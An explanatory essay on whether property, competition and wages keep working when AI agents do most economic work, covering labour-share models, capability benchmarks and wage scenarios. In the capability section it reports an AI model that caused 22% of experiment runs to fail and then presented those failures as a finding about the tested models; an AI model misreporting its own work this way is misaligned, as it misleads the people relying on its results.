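# Whether market economies can stay fair and stable when most economic agents are AI systems

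## What the question asks and the economics it needs

In a market economy, private firms and households determine what gets made and who receives it through what they buy and sell. Most adults sell their work for a wage and spend that wage on what other people produce. Economists developed their theories of this system, and legislatures wrote its laws, on the assumption that humans do the work and make the choices. AI companies are now trying to build systems that can do both. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, which can include buying and selling. The question is whether property, competition and wages would still give people a decent and dependable share of what the economy produces if AI agents did most of the work and trading.

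Private property gives owners the income from an asset and control over its use, which gives them a reason to look after it. Wage work is the main source of income for most working-age households, and it gives employees some power because they can withhold it. Competitive markets hold prices near costs. Credit moves spending power from savers to people who want to build or buy now. Elected governments tax the proceeds to pay for courts, schools and pensions, and they need the votes of people who live mostly on wages. These institutions depend on one another. People with no land or shares can still sell their work, so a society can tolerate very unequal ownership as long as work keeps its market value. If work loses that value, households will have to rely on income from property and support funded by taxes.

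### Three roles for an AI system

Economists who write about AI can have quite different things in mind, and their results do not carry over from one to another.

Much of the work on growth and wages treats AI as capital, meaning produced assets, such as chips, data centres, robots and software, that earn income for their owners. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, considers full automation, a state in which machines can do every economically valuable task, even if using them for some tasks would not be profitable. Fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate and lower the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. This result would hold even if the machines made no choices of their own, provided that they could replace workers and build more machines. It depends on how well machines substitute for people,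 and its consequences for households depend on who owns the machines.

An AI system can also be a delegate, which buys, sells, bargains or invests on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey this role in *An Economy of AI Agents* and expressly leave wages and growth to others. Their example of an instruction to a delegate is to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting from $100,000. A principal cannot spell out everything such an instruction leaves open, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. Developers face the same difficulty when they specify what a system should optimise in training. The result is a delegation gap, the difference between what an agent chooses and what would serve its principal best. Even if wages held up, the behaviour of delegates would still affect whether prices reflect what people want,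 whether a weak agent costs its user money, and whether pricing software drifts into collusion.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system owns things, or has a claim to them, in its own right. Hadfield and Koh raise it as a way of making agents accountable. A legislature could give an agent legal personhood so that others could sue it, but the agent would then need assets in its own name for a court to seize. Corporations already work like this, but shareholders have a claim on a corporation's profits, and it is not obvious who would have a claim on an agent's. If nobody did, some of the income from capital would go to no human being, and a theory of fair shares would have to settle whether an AI system can deserve a share.

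The same AI system can be both a delegate and capital. When a household rents a shopping agent, the agent acts for the household but belongs to a company that may earn more if the agent favours certain sellers. Human brokers have long had similar conflicts of interest.

### What would count as fair, and as stable

People who argue about whether markets are fair often mean different things by "fair". The least demanding meaning is that resources are used efficiently. An economy is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Waste is unfair in the sense that somebody goes without and nobody gains by it. But an economy in which one person owns every machine and all the bread may well be Pareto efficient, since feeding anyone else would leave the owner with less bread. The first welfare theorem, the best-known formal result in favour of competitive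 markets, concerns only efficiency.

Equal treatment in exchange is a different requirement, that people with the same money and the same wants should get the same terms. Suppose two buyers each value a refrigerator at $500, and the seller would accept $300. One buyer's agent gets it for $320, while the other's pays $480. Both sales go through, so no gains from trade are lost, but the second buyer pays $160 more because of worse software.

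Whether a distribution is just depends on what people end up with and what entitles them to it. Philosophers disagree about the standard, but any standard must account for the fact that even a perfectly impartial market gives nothing to a person who has nothing to sell.

Stability also has several parts. Ownership is stable when people keep what they hold under known rules and holdings do not become steadily more concentrated. Competition is stable when new firms can still enter and undercut the old ones. Spending and finance are stable when there are buyers for what the economy can produce and a fall in asset prices does not set off a chain of defaults. Political support is stable when voters and officials continue to back the rules, including taxes, even as their own interests shift. An economy can have some of these without the others. For example, a monopolist may have steady sales for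 decades after its last competitor has gone. Stability is also not good in itself, since a system as unjust as serfdom lasted for centuries.

### How competition sets pay

The economics of wages starts from the marginal product, the extra output gained from one more unit of an input. Take a bakery whose cakes bring in $10 each after the cost of ingredients:

- Four bakers make 100 cakes a day, and five bakers make 112.
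- The fifth baker adds 12 cakes, worth $120, so in a competitive market a baker's wage is $120 a day.

If bakers cost $90 a day, this bakery would gain $30 a day by hiring a fifth. Its rivals would gain too, and their competing bids would push the wage up. At $150, a fifth baker would lose the bakery $30 a day, so the owner would not hire one. All five earn $120, because any of them could be the fifth. The wage bill is then $600 out of $1,120, a labour share of about 54%, and the other $520 goes to whoever owns the ovens and the shop. The same rule sets the price of capital. If one more oven would add six cakes a day, a bakery will pay up to $60 a day to rent it, and the same is true of an AI system.

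The marginal product is a poor measure of what a worker deserves. The fifth baker's $120 depends on how many other bakers there are and how many ovens they share. It would change if either number did, even if the baker worked just as hard. The rule also assumes that employers compete for workers. A bakery that is the only employer in town can pay less than $120 and keep its staff.

A falling labour share does not by itself mean falling wages. Suppose output is 100 and labour's share is 60%, so workers receive 60. If output grows tenfold while the share drops to 6%, workers still receive 60. With a share of 12% their income would have doubled, and with 3% it would have halved. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* can therefore draw a confident conclusion about the direction of the labour share under full automation while leaving open whether wages rise or fall.

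### How near the premise is

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the most widely cited measure of what agents can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and the agent itself usually finishes them much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of November 2026, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public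 models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that have checkable answers.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between testers.

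An agent with a horizon of a day or more cannot necessarily do any job for a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer without an experienced employee's background. The tasks come from a few fields, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. When METR tried tasks that call for judgment in its November update, the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the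 bar" a year earlier.

Data from inside the AI companies support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. He puts the extrapolated horizons, at an 80% success rate, at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

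The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the labour market. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a steep rise in thirteen months, but the index covers only work that a client can describe in a brief and hand to a stranger.

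The research group Epoch AI tested models on the opposite kind, its own staff's regular tasks, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They count 65% as a failure because a manager would have sent back every one of those pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models being tested. The next month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best with 82%. None met the employee standard on any task, though two reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

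AI agents can now do a large minority of self-contained remote projects to a professional standard, but they still cannot take over an ordinary desk job at a small research group. None of these measures covers physical work. Most economic agents in 2026 are not AI systems, but at the present rate of improvement it would be rash to assume that such an economy is far off.

### Capability and adoption

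These figures all measure capability, or what a system can do when given a task. But employment and the labour share change through adoption, when firms and households actually hand tasks over. Adoption can differ greatly from capability because a firm cares about the cost of a finished, reliable result.

If a task takes an expert 27 hours at $60 an hour, it costs $1,620. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes, so an attempt that reads ten million and writes one million costs $120. Running the agent again after a failure may not help, since agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks near its horizon, always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. So if the agent succeeds half the time, the expert has to redo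 the other half, at an average cost of $810 per task. The firm then saves money only if checking the agent's work costs less than the remaining $690, or eleven and a half hours of the expert's time. At a success rate of 90%, the firm could afford 22 hours of checking, and using the agent would save money almost everywhere.

Adoption may therefore come in jumps, task by task. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

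Delegated trading can happen before any of this. Hadfield and Koh point out that algorithms already drive price-setting on digital platforms, and a household could leave its shopping to an agent while all its adults still had jobs. It is less clear how well agents trade. Researchers have few benchmarks for agents that deal with one another, and small differences from human behaviour can grow large once everyone in a market responds to them.

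## How wages and labour's share are set when machines can do all work

In a competitive market, the wage equals labour's marginal product even when machines can do the same work. Marginal product depends on how many machines there are, how closely they substitute for people and what else production needs.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2.

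Most economic models of automation build this in through the constant-elasticity production function, which gives output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If capital and labour each earn their marginal product, then:

capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

The ratio of capital income to labour income is therefore [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ, so a tenfold rise in capital per worker multiplies it by 10^ρ. Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio is 0.5. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, ρ is −1, the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share falls to about 5%. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.58 and capital's share rises to about 61%.

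| Elasticity | Capital share after the rise | Output | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | +43% | +104% | −98% |
| 1 | 33% | +115% | +115% | −78% |
| 2 | 61% | +196% | +72% | −46% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | +300% | no change | no change |

When the elasticity is low, the extra machines have too few people to run them, and most of the gain goes to workers. When it is high, machines stay useful as their number grows. In the third row, wages rise by 72% even though labour's share drops from 67% to 39%.

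The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour seems to have been low so far. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour in the United States. But those estimates come from an economy in which machines need workers. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once robots and AI systems can run and build other machines. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share then falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth.

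### What a worker is worth in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models how labour's share can tend to zero while wages stay positive. Restrepo assumes that AI systems can do any kind of work if they have enough compute, and that the economy's stock of compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" also covers the energy the machines use.

Replicating what a person does in an hour takes a certain amount of compute, which depends on the kind of work and can be very large. Restrepo assumes that even if patients value a human therapist's touch, enough compute could make up for its absence by providing a service that is better in other ways.

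Restrepo then distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

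Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. If people alone did this work, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until it was cheaper to use compute instead. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because its price might never rise that far.

This changes how people add to output. Before full automation, compute and human skill each make the other more productive, because firms need both. Afterwards, an hour of human work merely frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. If replicating that hour takes five units of compute, the worker adds exactly as much as five more units of compute would. Leaving aside the supplementary work that only people do, output becomes a simple sum:

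Y = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns the output from one unit of compute multiplied by the units needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work they can do. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this, since a firm would switch to compute if they cost more. This cap on wages does not rise as the stock of compute grows.

Suppose human skill is worth 100 units of compute and each unit produces $1 of output:

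- With 100 units of compute, output is $200. Workers earn $100, or 50%.
- With 10,000 units, output is $10,100. Workers still earn $100, which is now about 1%.

If AI systems also do scientific research, technology improves. This in effect raises A, so wages grow too, but labour's share still tends to zero.

For machines to do all work, they would need a great many chips as well as better software. Restrepo estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform 10^21. Even on the lower figure for the brain, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* uses a lower estimate for the brain, 10^15. On that estimate, with software as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The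 stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months, and at that pace it would match the computing power of eight billion people in roughly eight years.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would make 1% of what the whole workforce made before AI. Because competitive markets are efficient, the move cannot raise total output, so those workers must have been adding at least that much in the AI economy. Total wages are therefore no lower than before AI. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) quotes a related theorem by Caselli and Manning, in which new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods.

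This guarantee fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the AI-free zone would have to compete for it. It also covers only the total, so workers with particular skills can still lose badly. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, each breakthrough takes effect at once, and workers whose last remaining task is automated immediately lose their scarcity premium.

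### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look at the period before full automation. They rank tasks by the computation each requires and assume that machines can handle more of them over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one limits the value of the rest.

Automating another task pushes wages both up and down. Replacing scarce workers with plentiful machines raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into those tasks, which lowers wages. As automation continues, wages rise at first, then fall once too few human tasks remain.

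If one unit of capital does the work of one person, labour stays scarce only while capital per worker (K/L) is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per worker, the limit is about 91% of tasks. Beyond it, some people work on the same tasks as machines and earn the return on one unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with this much capital and strongly complementary tasks, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By 91% they have dropped by about 85% and the collapse is complete, even though machines still can't do the other 9% of tasks.

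Investment works against this. More machines per worker make labour scarce again and raise the limit, so wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Suppose there are always some tasks left that only people can do:

- If the fraction of such tasks shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.
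- If it shrinks more slowly, wages keep growing, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9% a year.
- At 1% a year, which Korinek and Suh treat as business as usual, wages grow by about 2% a year.

If machines can eventually do every task, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of other tasks. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

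These results and Restrepo's guarantee can both hold because their baselines differ. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where a large stock of machines makes labour valuable, and the collapse returns wages to what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. Wages could therefore stay above those of a world without machines and still fall far below today's.

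The size of the simulated fall deserves little weight. Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), points out that Korinek and Suh fit a production function to today's economy, then hold one of its parameters fixed while capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour. Holding a different combination of parameters fixed would fit today's economy equally well and could give almost any final wage. Korinek agreed there was no particular reason for the choice. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, which Korinek wrote with Trammell, makes the same criticism.

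### Returns to scale and scarce resources

Whether wages rise or fall depends partly on how much output grows when the numbers of people and machines both double. Output also doubles under constant returns to scale, but rises by less under decreasing returns, usually because something else, such as land, has not doubled. Trammell illustrates the difference with simple production functions. The table below applies three of them to one unit of labour, with capital rising from 3 units to 99.

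| Production function | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = K + L (constant returns, perfect substitutes) | 4 → 100 | 1 → 1 | 25% → 1% |
| Y = (√K + √L)² (constant returns, close substitutes) | 7.5 → 120 | 2.7 → 10.9 | 37% → 9% |
| Y = √(K + L) (decreasing returns, perfect substitutes) | 2 → 10 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 12.5% → 0.5% |

In the first row, contrary to common intuition, people still earn a decent wage for work a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If the kilowatt-hour can produce as much as the worker, its price rises to match. In the second row, people remain slightly different from machines, which is enough to quadruple their pay. Wages fall only in the third row, because every additional robot leaves less land or other resources for each worker.

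The third row exaggerates the role of resources by giving their owners half of all income. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* puts the actual share of natural resources below 5%. In one model it considers, that share is constant and all technical progress makes capital more productive. With a resource share of 5%, wages in this model fall only if the elasticity between capital and labour is above 20, but with a share of 50% the threshold drops to 2. The danger to wages would therefore grow if resources became scarcer, as Trammell and Patel expect in the very long run, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

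Korinek and Suh's results are more pessimistic. Their model assumes that owners of a fixed resource receive 10% of income and that there is no other technical progress. Under these assumptions, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so investment slows and automation overtakes it.

Wages can also fall when no resource is scarce. Suppose one sector uses only robots and another combines people with tools. When robots improve, investors move capital from tools to robots, and workers become less productive because they have fewer tools. If tools earn a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots. Wages therefore depend on what engineers choose to improve as well as on how much capital there is.

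### A smaller share of a larger output

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that in rich countries a lower labour share still raises wages. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per hour, and automation lowers the share but raises output per hour. Autor and Kausik prove that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it towards that level raises the average wage.

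They estimate that it is above that level in all twelve countries they study. For the United States, a 1% fall in labour's share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% rise in wages. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they calculate held wage growth back by about 6%.

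The theorem is sound, but the estimates are fragile. They assume that overall productivity stays fixed while labour's share changes, and the meaning of that assumption depends on the unit used to measure capital. For example, when the elasticity is exactly 1, close to the US estimate of 0.92, the formula puts the wage gain from a 1% fall in labour's share at λ × ln(k) − 1 per cent, where λ is labour's share and k is capital per hour of work. With a share of 60% and $200 of capital per hour, wages rise by 2.2%. If the same $200 is written as 0.2 thousand dollars, wages fall by 2%. Trammell similarly criticised Korinek and Suh, arguing that today's data do not determine which parameters stay fixed as automation advances.

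The historical figure also depends on how far the US labour share really fell. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute much of the apparent decline to measurement, according to *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* on the economics blog Noahpinion.

Even if the estimates were right, they would describe small changes from today's position. If labour's share keeps shrinking and capital per worker does not grow, a wage equal to that share of output must eventually fall. Autor and Kausik add that the average wage can rise while workers in some sectors lose, and that a lower labour share widens inequality when few people own capital. The result also holds only if automation or investment causes the fall in labour's share. If the share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too.

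### Whether the share would really reach zero

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise a great deal, but disputes Trammell and Patel's claim that it would approach 100%. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would require capital to accumulate without limit, and that people will pay for new machines only while the return covers depreciation, including obsolescence, plus the 3 to 5% a year that savers want for postponing consumption. A leading AI chip might lose 30% of its value in a year because better ones come out. For capital to keep accumulating, the return would then have to stay above about 33% a year forever, however many machines there already were.

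The objection is easy to quantify when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 2. The return on capital falls as machines accumulate, but never below what they would earn with no workers. Suppose that floor is 25% a year. Investment stops adding to the stock of machines when the return has fallen to 33%, at which point capital's share is 25/33, or 76%, and labour's is 24%. If the floor were 40%, the return could never fall to 33%, so accumulation would never stop and labour's share would tend to zero.

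Albrecht is right that these models assume capital will keep accumulating. Restrepo does not derive the growth of compute from people's saving decisions, but assumes it based on past trends. Korinek and Suh do model saving, but assume that the return on capital exceeds the sum of depreciation and the rate at which people discount the future. In their simulations of full automation, the return is 50% a year, depreciation is 10% and the discount rate is 4%. Raising depreciation to 30% would cut long-run growth from 18% a year to 8%, but capital would still accumulate.

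If machines are perfect substitutes for labour, the wage does not change and labour's share falls only because capital grows, as the first row of the table above shows. Albrecht is therefore also mistaken in saying that labour would become worthless in this case whatever the amount of capital. Correcting this makes the objection stronger, since accumulation is then necessary in this case too.

The best reply is that technical progress raises the return on investment. A floor of 25% that rises by 5% a year passes 33% within six years. The same progress makes old machines obsolete. When a chip twice as good comes out, the owner of an old one loses money, but the old chip still computes as much as before, and the next dollar of investment buys twice as much computing. Steady progress brings a steady rate of obsolescence and a rising return. Trammell and Patel themselves expect machines to go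 out of date faster.

Scarce land is a more serious obstacle. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, accumulation stops and labour keeps a positive share, as Albrecht predicts, but wages still fall to the return on a machine. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* adds continuing technical progress to a similar model. Capital then keeps growing and labour's share tends to zero, while landowners keep a constant share. The review also describes an exception, in which machines can build more machines without people but consumer goods still need human labour. If the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly 1, labour's share in that sector stays constant.

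Whether labour's share falls to exactly zero matters less than the debate suggests because, as Forethought notes, a share stuck below 5% would have much the same consequences for inequality and influence. The 24% share in the example above would be very different, since work would still bring in about a quarter of all income. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how long machines keep improving before land or energy limits them, and on how much people will still pay for services from other people.

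## What could keep human work valuable, and what the job data show so far

Labour's share falls towards zero in the models above because a machine can replace any worker, but buyers may not always accept the replacement. Concertgoers pay partly to hear humans play, and many patients would rather hear a diagnosis from a doctor even if a machine made it. Restrepo's cap on wages assumes that enough compute can make up for the absence of a person. If some buyers specifically want a person, the cap does not apply to that work, and its price can keep rising as other things get cheaper.

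### When spending shifts towards people

How labour's share changes depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. Human hours are limited, while machine output can keep doubling. With each doubling, buyers value one more unit of machine output less, relative to an hour of human service. Labour's share rises if that relative value falls by more than half, because spending on machine goods then falls relative to spending on people, and it shrinks if the value falls by less than half.

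Suppose households spend $90 of every $100 on machine goods and $10 on human services. Machine output then doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its original level, while the quantity of human services stays fixed.

| Fall in the relative value of a machine-made unit at each doubling | Human services' share of spending after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 2% |

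Even a mild preference for people can meet this condition, as Trammell shows in the Forethought essay with the following measure of wellbeing:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is machine goods per person and L is human services per person. Unlimited machine goods would give a person 10 units of wellbeing, and unlimited human services would add only 1. Yet with one unit of human services per person, the share of spending that goes to those services is 9% when there is one unit of machine goods per person, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. The share rises because each extra machine-made good adds less wellbeing than the one before, and almost none by the tenth.

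Human services are also a luxury in this example. With five units of machine goods per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services. The average person spends about half their budget on them, and the very rich spend about five-sixths. If a few people owned most of the capital, workers would depend heavily on what those owners chose to spend on service and companionship.

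Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility. They usually treat machines and consumer goods as a single kind of output, and assume that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they become.

### The case for a relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to shift toward the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now, because food became cheap and people can eat only so much. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that over 75% of such shifts between sectors come from rising incomes rather than changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as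 much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Imas also has experimental evidence from a study with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. In another study, with Kristof Madarasz, people offered about twice as much for a product once they learned that randomly chosen others could not have it. The desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy, so demand for exclusive goods could keep growing with income.

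A unique art print, however, is close to the most favourable case. Imas's broader evidence is that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Most of them have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so the figure is weak evidence of how many buyers would pay extra for a person. In a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2026, Imas said that economists lack the data to settle this. They would need to know, for example, how much more patients would pay for a human to deliver the diagnosis if machines did the rest of a doctor's job.

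Imas claims that labour's overall share will stay substantial, though not necessarily as high as it is now, because spending and jobs will move to the relational sector as other production becomes cheap.

### Why labour's share could still fall towards zero

Trammell's main objection is that inventors will keep creating new things for machines to make. In the year 1000, an economist in Mongolia could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, spending on singers is still negligible, because people buy cars and smartphones instead. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as competitors that couldn't sell the identical drink invented others.

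The same has happened to labour as a whole, according to a study by Joachim Hubmer that both sides cite. Richer American households spend more of their money on labour-intensive goods, and the country has become richer. Yet labour's share of income has fallen because firms found ever more uses for capital. Trammell therefore rejects Imas's suggestion that how billionaires spend today shows how people will spend in the future. He points out in a comment on Imas's essay that a rich household's budget in medieval England would not have predicted what an American on $40,000 now spends on human service.

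The Mongolian example is weaker than it looks because the new goods of the past thousand years also took human labour to make. Buyers have rarely had to choose between a person and a machine that was just as good. Singers are also a narrow category, and economies now spend far more on teachers and nurses than they did in the year 1000.

Trammell has other arguments that do not depend on this history:

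- **Time.** A human service takes up hours that the buyer could spend on something better. Some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi so strongly that they would not take a human-driven one for free.
- **Rivalry.** Armies, lawyers, marketing and cybersecurity are valuable because they outdo someone else's, so having more of them need not make people want them less.
- **Wants without a ceiling.** Some people would always pay for more years of life or more philanthropy. Others compete for status by owning more capital than their neighbours, and their wealth would grow faster than that of people who spend it on servants.

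Even if labour kept a noticeable share of income, most workers might not benefit. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could earn most of that share. If labour's share settled at 5% and stars took four-fifths of it, all other workers would split 1% of income.

Computing gives some evidence on how quickly buyers tire of what machines produce. In the conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. This fits Imas's argument. But Patel added that Nvidia's H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, despite a larger supply and better chips, because smarter models have made computing more useful. The higher price may reflect a temporary shortage, but if it persists as supply grows, it will support Trammell's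 argument.

Trammell has the better argument about the very long run, when machines can invent goods as well as make them. Imas's argument matters more for the decades before that, when a preference for human work could support many jobs even as labour's share of income declined.

### Delays, and which of them could last

Work can also stay with people because firms are slow to replace them. Telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to automate their operators' work, although the technology already existed. Imas says the operators found other work, but at lower pay. Imas considers such slow displacement one of the worst outcomes, because governments respond quickly to a jump in unemployment but may do little for people who drift into worse jobs.

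Forecasts often leave out such delays. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the standard measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. They found that these measures assess whether a machine could do a task but don't account for the economic, legal, ethical and social obstacles to using it.

Slow adoption of AI will probably protect human work for the shortest time, because firms that automate sooner can undercut those that wait. Physical work protects people only until robots can do it cheaply. Shortages of land and energy could last much longer, but a shortage raises wages only if human work relieves it, and these shortages raise the income of whoever owns the land and energy.

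Laws that require a human judge or pharmacist could last indefinitely, however good the machines become. But they may preserve very little work. If a law requires only a doctor's signature, one doctor could sign for thousands of machine diagnoses. The doctor would then earn money much as the owner of a scarce taxi licence does, and only for as long as voters accepted the extra cost.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

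*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a period in which these delays still matter. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and everyone else. It assumes AI affects only cognitive work, and each scenario specifies how much of that work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them.

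Replaced workers need time to find other jobs, mostly outside the cognitive occupations. Their old employers are also slow to cut wages, so some of the loss appears as unemployment. Firms need more capital as they automate, but the supply does not fully keep up, so the return on capital rises.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
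| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
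| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme case, AI takes over 27% of what workers did (90% of 30%). The pay for that work, about 16% of national income, goes to capital. Labour regains about five percentage points because machines do the work more cheaply, but loses about four because the return on capital rises. Labour's share therefore falls by 15 points, or a quarter. GDP rises by about a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI. Capital income rises by 81%. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers.

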